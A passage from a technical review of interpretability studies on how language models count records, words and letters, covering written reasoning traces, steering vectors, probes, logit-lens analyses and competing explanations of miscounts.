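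Blanking the trace removes the cities, the scores, any written numbering and any internal representation of progress together, so it doesn't show that the model reads an internal counter from the trace. Many of the traces were numbered, and the answer query could copy the last number. Blanking the unnumbered traces from the transplant test would be more informative.

The 1% for Qwen is surprisingly low, since a model that always answered "five" would be right 10% of the time. The records in the passage were still intact, and in Non-thinking mode Qwen counts one to five records correctly in 87 of 100 cases. So Qwen doesn't simply fall back on broad retrieval when it loses the trace. The answer query may no longer search the passage after a trace, or the long stretch of zero vectors may disrupt the model more generally. Replacing the trace with unrelated reasoning of the same length would help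 distinguish these explanations.

The passage matters more when the trace is a bullet list. Without the records, Qwen loses nine of its 100 correct totals and Gemma's score falls by 17. The answer query may attend to the records as well as the list. Alternatively, the list's states may represent progress less clearly when the model processes it without access to the records. With the trace blanked, Gemma still gets 30 totals right, three times what a constant answer would score, which suggests some information reaches the answer directly from the passage.

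Shan and colleagues also patched the answer state from one completed trace into another. In Thinking mode, patching at the last layer made Qwen give the source trace's total in 39 of 40 pairs and Gemma in 36 of 40. With bullet lists, Qwen did so in 31 pairs and Gemma in all 40. As with immediate answers, a patch this late can copy the numeral itself, so these results provide little evidence about how the trace produces the count.

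### Counting in parts

In theory, written steps should help a model count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that counting is inductive, because one must reach six before reaching seven. A transformer processes all input positions in parallel, and its fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. If the model writes down each intermediate value, the next step can start from it, which under ideal assumptions makes counting perfectly accurate.

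Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, found that asking real models for steps often did not help. They used lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple", presented each list either plain or divided into parts by vertical bars, and asked either for the total alone or for steps first. To get steps for a plain list, they added only an instruction to count step by step. For a divided list, they asked the model to report a count for each part and then add them up. Parts had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

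The table shows the accuracy for the shortest and longest lists in the main comparison.

| Model | Items | Plain, total only | Plain, steps | Divided, total only | Divided, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama3-8B | 11–20 | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama3-8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B | 11–20 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
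| Gemma3-27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 51–60 | 70% | 58% | 37% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51–60 | 52% | 95% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For four of the five models, writing steps without dividing the list has little effect or lowers accuracy, and dividing the list helps only if the model also writes the partial counts. Hasani and colleagues conclude that neither measure is enough without the other, but Gemini is an exception, gaining at least 30 points from either one alone at both lengths in the table. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model they tested separately, is another exception. On divided lists of 41 to 50 items, it gets 75% right when it gives only the total and 52% when it writes the steps.

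When the other models give only the total for a divided list, they sometimes report the size of its largest part instead. This mistake accounts for 43.6% of Llama's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Because the count restarts after each bar, the size of the largest part is also the highest running count the model reaches. This fits the earlier finding that a model may answer with its highest running count.

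When a model writes out partial counts, most of the difficulty is in getting those counts right. Llama adds up its partial counts correctly 96% of the time but gets the partial counts right only 48% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 86% and 53%.

The decline on longer lists is harder to explain if the model counts each part independently. A list of 11 to 20 items has about two parts, so Qwen2.5-7B's 95% accuracy implies that it handles each part correctly about 97.5% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy with six parts, or roughly 45 items, should be $0.975^6\approx 86\%$. The measured accuracy is 24%. Errors in adding six numbers explain some of the gap, but the model also seems to count each part less reliably when there are more parts, even though the parts are no larger.

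One likely reason is that the model has trouble finding the right part. When Hasani and colleagues labelled the parts in the input "part1", "part2" and so on, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on lists of 31 to 40 items was 64%, compared with 38% with vertical bars and 39% with slashes between the parts and spaces between the items. A label lets the model match the line it is writing to a place in the list. Even with labels, accuracy was only 32% on lists of 41 to 50 items.

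### Where the partial counts go

Hasani and colleagues then traced the partial counts through Qwen2.5-7B. When the model writes the number for a part, its attention peaks on the last item of that part and the last comma before it, most strongly in layers 19 to 23. When the model writes the total, it attends in the same layers to the partial counts it has written and hardly at all to the original list.

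CountScope, a tool from earlier work by Hasani and colleagues, reads a count by inserting a state into a blank prompt. It detected the size of each part at the same places. The last comma reliably encodes this size in every part. After the first part, the evidence weakens at the last item and strengthens at the vertical bar. Restarting the count spoils a total given immediately, but it helps here because it keeps each count within the range the model handles well.

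To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers let it process the list and then set the states of a part's last item and last comma to zero at all layers. The probability of the correct partial count dropped sharply. They also blocked individual attention heads from reading these tokens. Blocking heads in layer 22 had the largest effects, with head 13 mattering most for the partial counts and head 1 for the total. The model evidently uses partly different heads to read the list and to add up the partial counts it has written. Some heads that attended strongly to the tokens had little effect when blocked, which the researchers attribute to parallel paths that make up for a blocked head.

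Their patching test exchanges states between two written answers. If the partial counts are 7, 4 and 8 in one and 5, 6 and 3 in the other, the totals are 19 and 14. The researchers swap the states from layers 18 to 24 at the second partial count, including the colon and the space before the number. The visible text still says 4 in the first answer and 6 in the second, but the totals now shift towards

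$$7+6+8=21\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5+4+3=12.$$

The model thus computes the total from the internal states at its written partial counts. These states include the number it has just written, so the swap has much the same effect as rewriting the digit. The swap is good evidence that the trace serves as a working memory, but not that a counter runs without visible numbers. The unnumbered city lists are a better test of that, despite the uncertainty about bookmarks.

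### Why steps helped with cities but not with apples

The two studies seem to disagree about whether written steps help. Shan and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, while Hasani and colleagues found that steps without dividers were mostly useless. The studies used different items, instructions and models.

The most plausible explanation is that the items are identical. Dai and Fan's point about identical letters also applies to apples. A model can find "Seoul" in the passage again, but not the thirteenth "apple". Dividers give it a few places where it can attach a number. Results from three of Dai and Fan's models independently support this explanation. These models could follow chains of pointers and streams of updates at up to several times the length at which they lost count. In those tasks, the current value has a name that the model can write down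 and look up again.

The distinction between prompted steps and native reasoning seems less important, because prompted steps can work very well. With Thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B listed every city in order and gave the right total in 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so in 229. But that prompt specified exactly what to write. The prompt for plain lists said only to count step by step before giving the answer in a fixed format, so some of the models may have written little of use.

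The effect also varies between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, gained 43 points from steps on plain lists of 51 to 60 identical items. Among Dai and Fan's six open models, turning on native reasoning raised the number of identical items one model could count by 64% and another by 113%, but lowered it by 40% in a third, which kept recounting the items in groups until it ran out of tokens. A reasoning model can evidently find some way to count identical items, though not reliably.

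No experiment has yet varied the items while keeping the model and the prompt the same. Shan and colleagues' bullet-list prompt would suit such a test. If Qwen3-8B had to list ten copies of the record about Seoul instead of ten different cities, it could still write one line per record, but the line it had just written would no longer show its place in the list. A sharp drop from its near-perfect score would point to the items as the main cause.

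## Steering: adding a count direction

Transplanting a trace item carries over a city and its score along with any count, so it can't show whether a model keeps its place by counting or by using the last city on the list. Steering is an attempt to change only the count. The researcher adds one chosen vector to the residual stream, rather than copying a whole state from another run, and checks whether the answer changes as intended.

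### Making the vector

The simplest way to find a count direction is to average the model's states at the third record of many passages, do the same for the sixth record, and subtract the first average from the second. The cities vary from passage to passage, so their contributions largely cancel. The difference reflects whatever sixth records share and third records lack. This includes the running index, but also a later position in the text, unless the passages vary that too.

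The choice of groups determines what the vector represents. *CountSteer* (2025), which steers an image generator, subtracts the average state for images with the wrong number of objects from the average for images with the right number. That vector points towards correct counts in general, not a particular number.

A linear probe offers a second recipe. It predicts the count as $w\cdot h+b$, so moving the state $h$ along the weights $w$ raises the prediction. If $v$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length one, the steered state is

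$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. In the same notation, a patch is $h'=h+(h_{\text{source}}-h)$. It adds everything that distinguishes the two runs at that position, whereas steering adds a single component whose size the researcher chooses. Patching can therefore succeed where steering fails, if the difference that matters lies outside $v$.

Steering could help test whether the model uses the cities in trace items to keep its place. A researcher could take the difference between the activations at the sixth and fifth trace items, average it over many passages with different cities, and add the result to the model's activations. The averaged vector would contain no particular city, so if adding it made the model skip a record, the model could not be using a city to keep its place.

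The standard controls are to run the procedure at zero strength, which checks that the added code does nothing by itself, and to add a random direction of equal length, which shows how much any push of that size disturbs the model. A count direction can easily have more effect than a random one. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4000}\approx 0.016$, so a random push barely moves the state along any particular direction that later layers read. A stricter control would be a direction along which real states vary for some other reason, such as the difference between two cities.

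### Pushing the third record

Shan and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the states at the end of every record in 20 ten-record passages (200 states per model) and used its weights as the direction. Neither model had given a correct total for ten records, so they tested the direction on ten three-record passages per model, all of which the model had counted correctly. They added the direction at every token of the third record, one layer at a time, with a strength of plus or minus one standard deviation of the projections onto it.

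Gemma-4-E4B answered three every time. Qwen3-8B gave 720 steered answers (36 layers, two signs and ten passages), and eight changed. Steering upward changed seven answers, at layers 19 and 21, but six of those fell to two and one rose to four. Steering downward changed one answer from three to two, at layer 18. Only two of the 720 answers therefore changed as intended. Random directions also made Qwen undercount, and steering at zero strength changed no answers.

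When steering toward a higher count lowers the answer from three to two, the added vector seems to disrupt the model's counting. It may make the third record harder for later heads to detect, so the model counts only the other two. That would also explain why random directions have a similar effect.

### Moving an apple to sixth place

The test followed a more successful one by Hasani and colleagues on short lists of fruit. For each layer and list position, they averaged the model's states over different fruits. To make the third apple act like a sixth, they added the sixth-position average to its state and subtracted the third-position average. They did this in layers 21 to 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers and let the model compute the rest.

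The effect score is the mean of the rise in the intended answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's probability. For shifts of one, two, three and four places, the scores are 0.69, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.60. Disruption alone can raise the score by lowering the original answer's probability, but that fall can't exceed 1, so a score of $s$ implies that the intended answer's probability rose by at least $2s-1$. For the four shifts, these minimum rises are 0.38, 0.32, 0.70 and 0.20.

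The same calculation gives weaker support for the results on images. Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also takes images, scores 0.47, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.25, and only the 0.62 guarantees any gain. Hasani and colleagues report no random-direction control for either model. This hardly matters for text, since a random direction would rarely favour one specific number, but disruption remains a possible explanation for the image results.

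The vectors from fruit lists also shift the count in lists of animals. Hasani and colleagues report an average score of 0.72 and an average accuracy of 68% in that test. Accuracy rises from 54% for a shift of one place to 81% for a shift of four. So the vectors aren't specific to fruit, though they could still represent place in the list.

### Why one worked and the other did not

The two tests differ in almost every respect.

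| | Shan and colleagues | Hasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Three records in about 10,000 tokens | List of one to nine items |
| Site | Every token of the last record | One list item |
| Layers | Each layer separately | Layers 21 to 26 together |
| Direction | One ridge direction for all running indices | Difference between the averages for two positions |
| Strength | One standard deviation, up or down | Full distance between the two averages |
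| Outcome | Written number | Probabilities of the intended and original numbers |

The steering site is the best-supported explanation. When Hasani and colleagues set the activations of a list's last item to zero, the probability of the correct number fell by 0.95 on average. In the long passages, however, restoring the complete states at the last tokens of all the records barely changed the expected count, so there was little reason to expect a larger effect from adding a single direction at one record. The steering covered the whole record, but the direction came only from last tokens and may have little to do with the count at other tokens. If the heads at the answer query average over the records, the two unsteered records would also dilute the change.

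Steering in the last 24 of Gemma's 42 layers was also almost certain to produce a null result, because replacing whole records has little effect after layer 18.

The choice of direction may matter too. A single ridge direction represents the count as a straight line, but the centroids at the records form a curve. Suppose the ten states lay at equal steps of 20° around a half circle of radius one. The third would be at $(0.77, 0.64)$ and the sixth at $(-0.17, 0.98)$. Adding the difference of their averages would move the third state exactly to the sixth. By symmetry, a linear regression would find only the horizontal direction, and moving the third state horizontally by the right amount would give $(-0.17, 0.64)$. That point is about as far from the sixth state as neighbouring counts are from each other, and it lies well inside the circle, where no normal state occurs.

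The regression may also have learned text position instead of the count. Adding the direction would then make the third record resemble one later in the text, which shouldn't change the total.

The strength of the push is harder to judge because Shan and colleagues tried only one non-zero size. A running index that takes each value from one to ten equally often has a standard deviation of 2.9, so at the end of a record, a push of one standard deviation would move a perfect probe's reading from three to about six, which is a sizeable change. However, they measured the standard deviation over whole records, and it could be different at the ends. They may also have missed a small effect, particularly in Gemma, by looking only at the number the model wrote. Measuring the expected count, as they did for patching, would show whether Gemma's answers shifted slightly or not at all.

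### Steering with the right answer supplied

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, steered a model that counts objects in images. They trained a classifier to read the true count from the state at the last token of the prompt, with a weight vector $w_c$ for each count $c$ from one to nine. If the true count is $y$ and the model's answer is $\hat y$, the steered state is

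$$x'=x+\alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert},$$

where $\text{RMS}(x)$ is the length of $x$ divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. They varied $\alpha$ from 5 to 65. In a state with about 900 coordinates, roughly the size for a model this small, the weakest push is a sixth as long as the state itself and the strongest is more than twice as long.

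The experiment covered one model, InternVL2-1B, and four sets of synthetic images with one to nine shapes on a white background. Steering along the classifier's direction raised accuracy from about 27% to a peak near 46% on images whose objects differed in both colour and shape, and by 6 to 8 points on the two sets in which all objects had the same shape. Random directions left accuracy near the baseline at low strengths and reduced it at higher ones. Steering too strongly along the classifier's direction also lowered accuracy, which fell below the baseline at a strength of around 45 on images with one colour and several shapes.

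The peaks are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many strengths tried on the same 234 test images. The formula also doesn't specify how to steer states where the model's answer is already right, since the two weight vectors are then identical and their difference has no direction. Yet some of these states must have been steered, because accuracy could only fall below the baseline if some right answers became wrong.

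A more basic problem is that the researcher must know the right answer before building the vector. If a vector can make the model say "seven", it will raise accuracy whenever the researcher applies it to images with seven objects, whether or not the model had registered seven. Researchers could test for this by steering towards deliberately wrong counts. If the model gave those answers just as readily, the gain in accuracy would come from the researcher's knowledge. Even with the right answer built into the vector, more than half the answers were wrong on the set with the largest gain.

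### Influence and use

The experiment on images does show that the classifier's direction can influence the output in a way that random directions can't. It is a further step to say that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. For a small push, the change in the difference between two logits is approximately

$$\alpha\, g\cdot v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in the state that changes this difference fastest. In an unmodified run, the direction contributes in proportion to how much states normally vary along it. If they vary by one unit and the researcher adds twenty, the effect is about twenty times anything the direction normally does, even before the approximation breaks down. The push of one standard deviation used by Shan and colleagues was conservative in this respect. Success at that strength would have revealed more about normal processing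 than success with a vector as long as the state, but a cautious push is also more likely to find nothing.

To show that the model normally uses $v$, one could compare unmodified runs with the same true count and test whether their differences along $v$ predict which number the model writes. Removing those differences should then make the answers depend less on them. Shan and colleagues removed three count directions from the answer state, which is closer to such a test than any of the steering experiments.

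The formula also shows how a direction can predict the label but fail to steer the model. A probe is trained only to predict the label, regardless of how much its direction $v$ affects the output. If $v$ is nearly orthogonal to $g$, adding it has little effect on the output, even when the probe is accurate.

El-Shangiti and colleagues looked for such a mismatch by training one probe on the true count and another on the count the model gives. They measured how well the main directions in the two probes' weights aligned, from zero (at right angles) to one (identical). Alignment was close to zero for the nonlinear probes and limited for the logistic classifiers, even when the best layers for the two probes were near each other. They conclude that the models encode the correct count but that this encoding is only weakly coupled to the answer. However, with 936 training images and hundreds of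 coordinates, many different weights can fit the same labels. Training two probes on the true count from different starting points would show how much misalignment to expect by chance.

They then used their probes without steering. A detector predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is wrong, and if so, a second prompt tells the model it was wrong and asks it to count again. On the images with varied colours and shapes, this raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, while prompting it again on every image lowered accuracy to 23.5%. Across four models and five datasets, gains ranged from 0.5 to 15.6 points. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by the concrete decisions and interventions they enable. By that standard, the detector is the more useful result, because it doesn't need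 the right answer when it is used.

### From images to long text

The experiments on images apply only partly to scattered records. The model doesn't have to search through 10,000 tokens to count at most nine shapes in a picture, and it may store the count in different places. *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image tokens as a group hold most of the counting information up to about layer 15. Hasani and colleagues could often read the count better from background patches than from the objects. In their largest images, the correct number received an average probability of 0.61 from the background and 0.42 from the objects. They think the count information spreads because every patch can attend to every other in the vision encoder, before the language layers begin. In a text, a record's state can reflect only what came before it.

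The last token of the prompt is a better point of comparison, because the model has to produce a number there in both tasks. Shan and colleagues' steering test did not intervene at this position. The closest counterpart to the image experiment would take the difference between the average answer states for two totals and add it at "Total:", using several strengths and some deliberately wrong targets. This would probably work best for small totals, because the averages for adjacent high totals are so close together. A vector that moves the average state from nine to ten would be small compared with the variation among passages with nine records, so many of those passages would probably keep their original answer.

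## Competing explanations of wrong counts

In the long passages, the answer states for nine and ten records lie so close together that a model could easily confuse the two totals. But a model can also write the wrong number even when its internal states distinguish the totals well. Some researchers therefore attribute wrong counts to the model never forming a precise count, while others think it forms one but loses it before the output. Most of the evidence for this later loss comes from short lists and single words.

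### Counts that never become precise

Shan and colleagues attribute wrong counts to noise from broad retrieval, and their strongest evidence is the growing overlap between answer states. The link between this overlap and wrong answers is less direct, because they grouped passages by true total, not by whether the model counted them correctly. If overlap causes the errors, the answer states of miscounted passages should lie closer to those of the wrong total.

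Hasani and colleagues attribute the counting limit to model depth, because in their tests on lists of fruit, higher counts became readable only in later layers. On this view, two models with the same architecture should fail at about the same count, however they were trained.

### A late block that writes the wrong number

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times a word occurs in a list such as "apple apple apple". When the word occurred ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly.

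A linear probe on the last token of the prompt nevertheless predicts the number of repeats with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onward. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and fails to route it to the output. But the probe's 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeats, differ only in the number of repeats, so the count can be predicted from the prompt's length. A state that encoded only the position of the last token would produce the same result.

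The $R^2$ values also vary in a way that doesn't match the models' success. Labels spread evenly from 3 to 15 have a variance of 14. At the layer where Llama-3.2-3B settles on its wrong answer, $R^2$ is 0.95, which leaves a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.05\times 14}\approx 0.84.$$

Rounding would then give the right number only about 45% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B does answer correctly, yet $R^2$ in its final layer is even lower, at 0.84.

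To find where the wrong number appears, Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each late feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block in layer 14 changes the leading number from 12 to 8. The leading number before that block is 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words, so the overwritten number is usually wrong too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the block in layer 26 changes the leading number from 10 to 14.

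Venkatesh then set these blocks' outputs to zero. In the larger model, he also replaced the output with its average over lists of ten different words. The table shows the resulting answers.

| Number of repeats | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unmodified | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 block zeroed | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 block zeroed | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
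| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 block averaged | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Zeroing the block in the smaller model corrects none of the wrong answers and makes the one right answer wrong. The last row is much better evidence for a routing failure. Its answers are right or off by one and rise with the length of the list, which would be impossible if the model had no information about that length. But each answer comes from a single prompt, and replacing other late blocks in the same way would show whether the effect is specific to this block.

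The error also depends on the format. Separating the words with commas, new lines or vertical bars makes Llama-3.2-3B answer 10, and the layer 26 block then favours the right answer over the wrong one. Llama-3.2-1B stays wrong with any separator. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict, since commas fix the count in the main comparison but no separator does in a later test. Llama-3.2-1B correctly counts ten repeats of the digit 1 or 0, but it answers 8 for every word or letter tested.

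### Retraining nine rows of the output matrix

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models miscount because their final states for different counts differ only in directions at right angles to the unembedding matrix's rows for the digits. The logit of "7" is the dot product of the final state with the row for "7", so differences in those directions don't change the digit logits.

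His main experiments use Qwen3-8B, one of the two models studied on the long passages. The model is given a paragraph that mentions, say, cats and some similar animals, and has to output the number of cats. Passage length and the number of distractors vary independently of the count, so length is a less serious confound than in the repeated-word lists. For counts from one to nine, a linear probe recovers the right number in 98.7% of cases. Even when the model's choice is restricted to the nine digits, it picks the right one in 13.7% of cases, hardly better than the 11% expected by chance.

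The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and any digit row is at most 0.032 in absolute value, compared with an average of about 0.013 for random directions and 0.115 for a probe that predicts the model's next token. But a regression's weights may not point in the direction the states move as the count rises. The difference between average states is a better estimate of that direction, and its similarity is 0.038, about three times the random value. Garcia still describes this as near random.

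To test the explanation, he retrained only the rows for "1" to "9", which contain 36,864 numbers, and left everything else unchanged.

| Test on Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | Nine rows retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, choice among nine digits | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Counting letters, choice among nine digits | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Addition, choice among nine digits | 93.3% | 100% |
| Length of a list, choice among nine digits | 57.7% | 99.2% |
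| Counting objects, free generation | 7.2% | 0% |

Better digit rows help only when the reply starts with a digit, so the repair fails in free generation, where the model starts with words or other non-digit tokens. As controls, Garcia assigned the trained rows to the wrong digits, which removed the gain, and to random other tokens, which left accuracy at baseline. The trained rows therefore contain digit-specific information.

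Nine rows trained on correct counts are a linear classifier, so like any probe, they show only that the final state contains information about the count. They don't show that the original rows caused the errors, as the word "repair" suggests. Garcia's results on more natural prompts, such as a sentence about the dogs someone saw in a park, make it doubtful that they did. The unmodified model is right 88.7% of the time on these prompts, although the average similarity between the count direction and the digit rows is 0.015, no higher than on the synthetic passages, so the model can evidently count well even when alignment is poor by this measure.

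The repair also works unevenly, giving the right answer in 92% of cases when the count is one, 31% when it is seven and 72% when it is nine. Garcia attributes the weak results to competition from tokens that aren't digits, but these accuracies were measured by choosing among the nine digits only, so other tokens can't have affected them. More likely, a linear classifier confuses counts in the middle of the range more easily than those at the ends because they have neighbours on both sides.

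He improved accuracy in free generation with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. Applying it to the query and value matrices of the attention heads raised accuracy to 83.1%, averaged over five runs on a mixture of tasks. He takes this as evidence that attention fails to pass the count on in a usable form. However, in a single-run comparison on counting alone, training the feed-forward blocks gave 96.0% and training the query and value matrices gave 63.5%. Training on correct counts can evidently improve the answers by changing different parts of the model, so the part where a fix works isn't good evidence of where the fault is.

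### Counting letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested whether models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-2 families could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The 10,000 prompts were balanced between correct answers of one, two and three. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

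Linear probes did much better, even on words absent from their training data. At the last token of the word, they recovered the letter count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in early layers but below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost before it reaches the answer position, which is a different problem from suppression in the last layers.

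For suppression itself, the main evidence comes from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues took prompts that the model answered wrongly and measured, at successive points in the network,

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{written digit})-P(\text{correct digit}).$$

The last layer increased this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Nearly all the increase in Llama came from the final feed-forward block, while in Qwen the final attention heads also contributed.

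But this measure, the probability of the written digit minus that of the correct one, would rise even if nothing suppressed the correct digit. Suppose both digits have a probability of 0.001 in a middle layer, and the written digit ends at 0.6 and the correct one at 0.3. The gap grows from zero to 0.3 although the correct digit became far more likely. The gap has to be positive at the end because the sample contains only wrong answers, and probabilities read through the logit lens often become distinct only in late layers. Tracking the probability of the correct digit alone would be more informative.

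Activation patching gives some independent support. When the researchers copied the clean output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B into a run with a changed word or letter, the model's preference for the clean run's right answer fell by about 10% to 15% of the possible recovery. No head clearly carried the letter count. These tests used only clean prompts on which the model preferred the right answer, so they show that a head can lower the preference for a correct answer, but not that it causes wrong ones. To test that, researchers would need to replace the suspected components on prompts the model answers wrongly, as Venkatesh did for word lists.

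### Different models, different wrong numbers

These studies disagree about the cause, but each proposes one that should hold across models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by giving seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common words, rare words, foreign words, words in mixed scripts, or random strings of letters and digits.

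In the table, the even–odd gap is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all kinds of items. The last column covers only common words.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Even–odd gap, in points | Wrong answers that are too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | 10 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | 40 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | 36 | 75% |
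| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 39 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | 24 | 94% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | 5 | 95% |

Ait Hou and colleagues distinguish three main types of failure. Some models give a nearby even number when the correct count is odd, OLMo favours a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama undercounts. The even-number error is clearest in Qwen2.5-32B. When counting common words, it usually answers "12" for eleven items, and its accuracy goes from 100% at ten items to 5% at eleven, 75% at twelve and 25% at thirteen.

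They put Gemma-2-27B in the same group, but its accuracy on common words is 75% at ten items, 10% at both eleven and twelve, and zero from thirteen onward. Its even–odd gap comes almost entirely from lists of ten, so this looks more like undercounting than a preference for even numbers. If Gemma is undercounting, it is less surprising that a remedy for Qwen fails in Gemma.

Like the other researchers, they found that a probe can recover the right number when the model writes the wrong one, in 85% to 96% of wrong answers, compared with about 7% after shuffling the labels. The common words are single tokens, so the probe could again be inferring the count from the length of the prompt. A separate result is harder to attribute to prompt length. The models write a number such as 11 in two steps, and the researchers supplied the first "1" on lists of 11, 13 or 15 items. In Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B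 and Gemma-2-27B, the logit lens then favoured the correct second digit at intermediate depth and the wrong one only in late layers.

### Eight cases and 112 cases

They then looked for a late feed-forward block whose output pushes the model towards the wrong digit, and multiplied that output by −0.5. Doing this at the best layer corrected six of eight wrong answers by Qwen2.5-32B. In a similar trial with eight cases, the success rate for Gemma-2-27B appeared to be about 0.69.

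These estimates were far too high because the researchers had chosen the best layer on the same cases they used to measure its success. To correct for this, they collected all wrong answers on odd-length lists of common words, split them into random halves, picked the best of 16 layers on one half and measured its success on the other. Over 20 splits, the average success rate was 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B and only 0.055 for Gemma-2-27B, which had 112 wrong answers.

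Choosing the best of several layers can greatly inflate a result. If each of 16 layers truly corrected 20% of errors, independently of the others, the best layer would correct at least half of eight cases in about 60% of searches. This can't fully explain the Gemma result, however. At a true rate of 5.5%, fewer than one search in a thousand would find a layer that corrects five of eight cases, so the eight cases were probably also unusually easy to correct.

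Even the corrected rates overstate the benefit, since they leave out answers that were already right. When applied to all 1,300 prompts, the intervention corrected 84 of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers and made 182 right ones wrong.

Steering with class means involves a similar trade-off. The researchers subtracted the average state for the number the model wrote from the average for the true count, and added two, four or eight times this difference to the state at the last position. At best, steering corrected 33% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 43% in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma-2-27B. Steering Gemma on lists it had counted correctly reduced its accuracy from 100% to 35%. As in the steering experiment on images, the vector is also calculated using the true count.

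Setting the probe's reading to the right count had no effect. Dai and Fan found the same in six open models that count identical letters. Moving the final token's state along the count direction left the answer unchanged almost everywhere, while copying that token's whole state from another prompt made the model output the first token of that prompt's answer. This still worked after they reset the count coordinate to its old value. The output evidently doesn't depend on the number that the probe reads at this position. This fits Garcia's view that the count lies where the output can't use it, but the result would also follow if the probe were reading a by-product such as prompt length.

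### Varying one thing at a time

The explanations make different predictions when one feature of the task changes and the others stay fixed. The table gives the most natural prediction in each case. It groups routing failure with late suppression because both attribute the error to late components that favour a wrong number.

| Explanation | Higher count | Longer context | Different items | Different answer format |
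|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping states | Steady loss of accuracy, with errors near the true count | Loss if the extra text draws attention from the records | Matters if some items are easier to find | No effect |
| Too few layers | Failure beyond a limit set by depth | No effect | Little effect | No effect on immediate answers |
| Late components favour a wrong number | Particular wrong numbers, perhaps with recoveries at higher counts | Little effect | Large effect if the items trigger the preference | Large effect for the same reason |
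| Misaligned digit rows | Errors at all counts | No effect | Little effect | Large effect, since number words use other rows |

Researchers have varied the count more thoroughly than any other factor. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy recovers at twelve items, which contradicts both a steady loss and a limit set by depth but fits a late preference for certain numbers. Training also matters at a fixed depth, since instruction tuning widens the base model's even–odd gap on common words from 47 points to 77 without adding layers. On Shan and colleagues' long passages, however, median accuracy falls steadily as the count rises, which the overlap explanation predicts.

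Context length greatly affects counting accuracy in some models. With five records, Ministral-3-8B's immediate answers are right 73% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 17% at 20,000. Neither misaligned digit rows nor a shortage of layers would explain this drop, since the number of records stays the same. A late component could still be involved if the longer text changed the state that reaches it.

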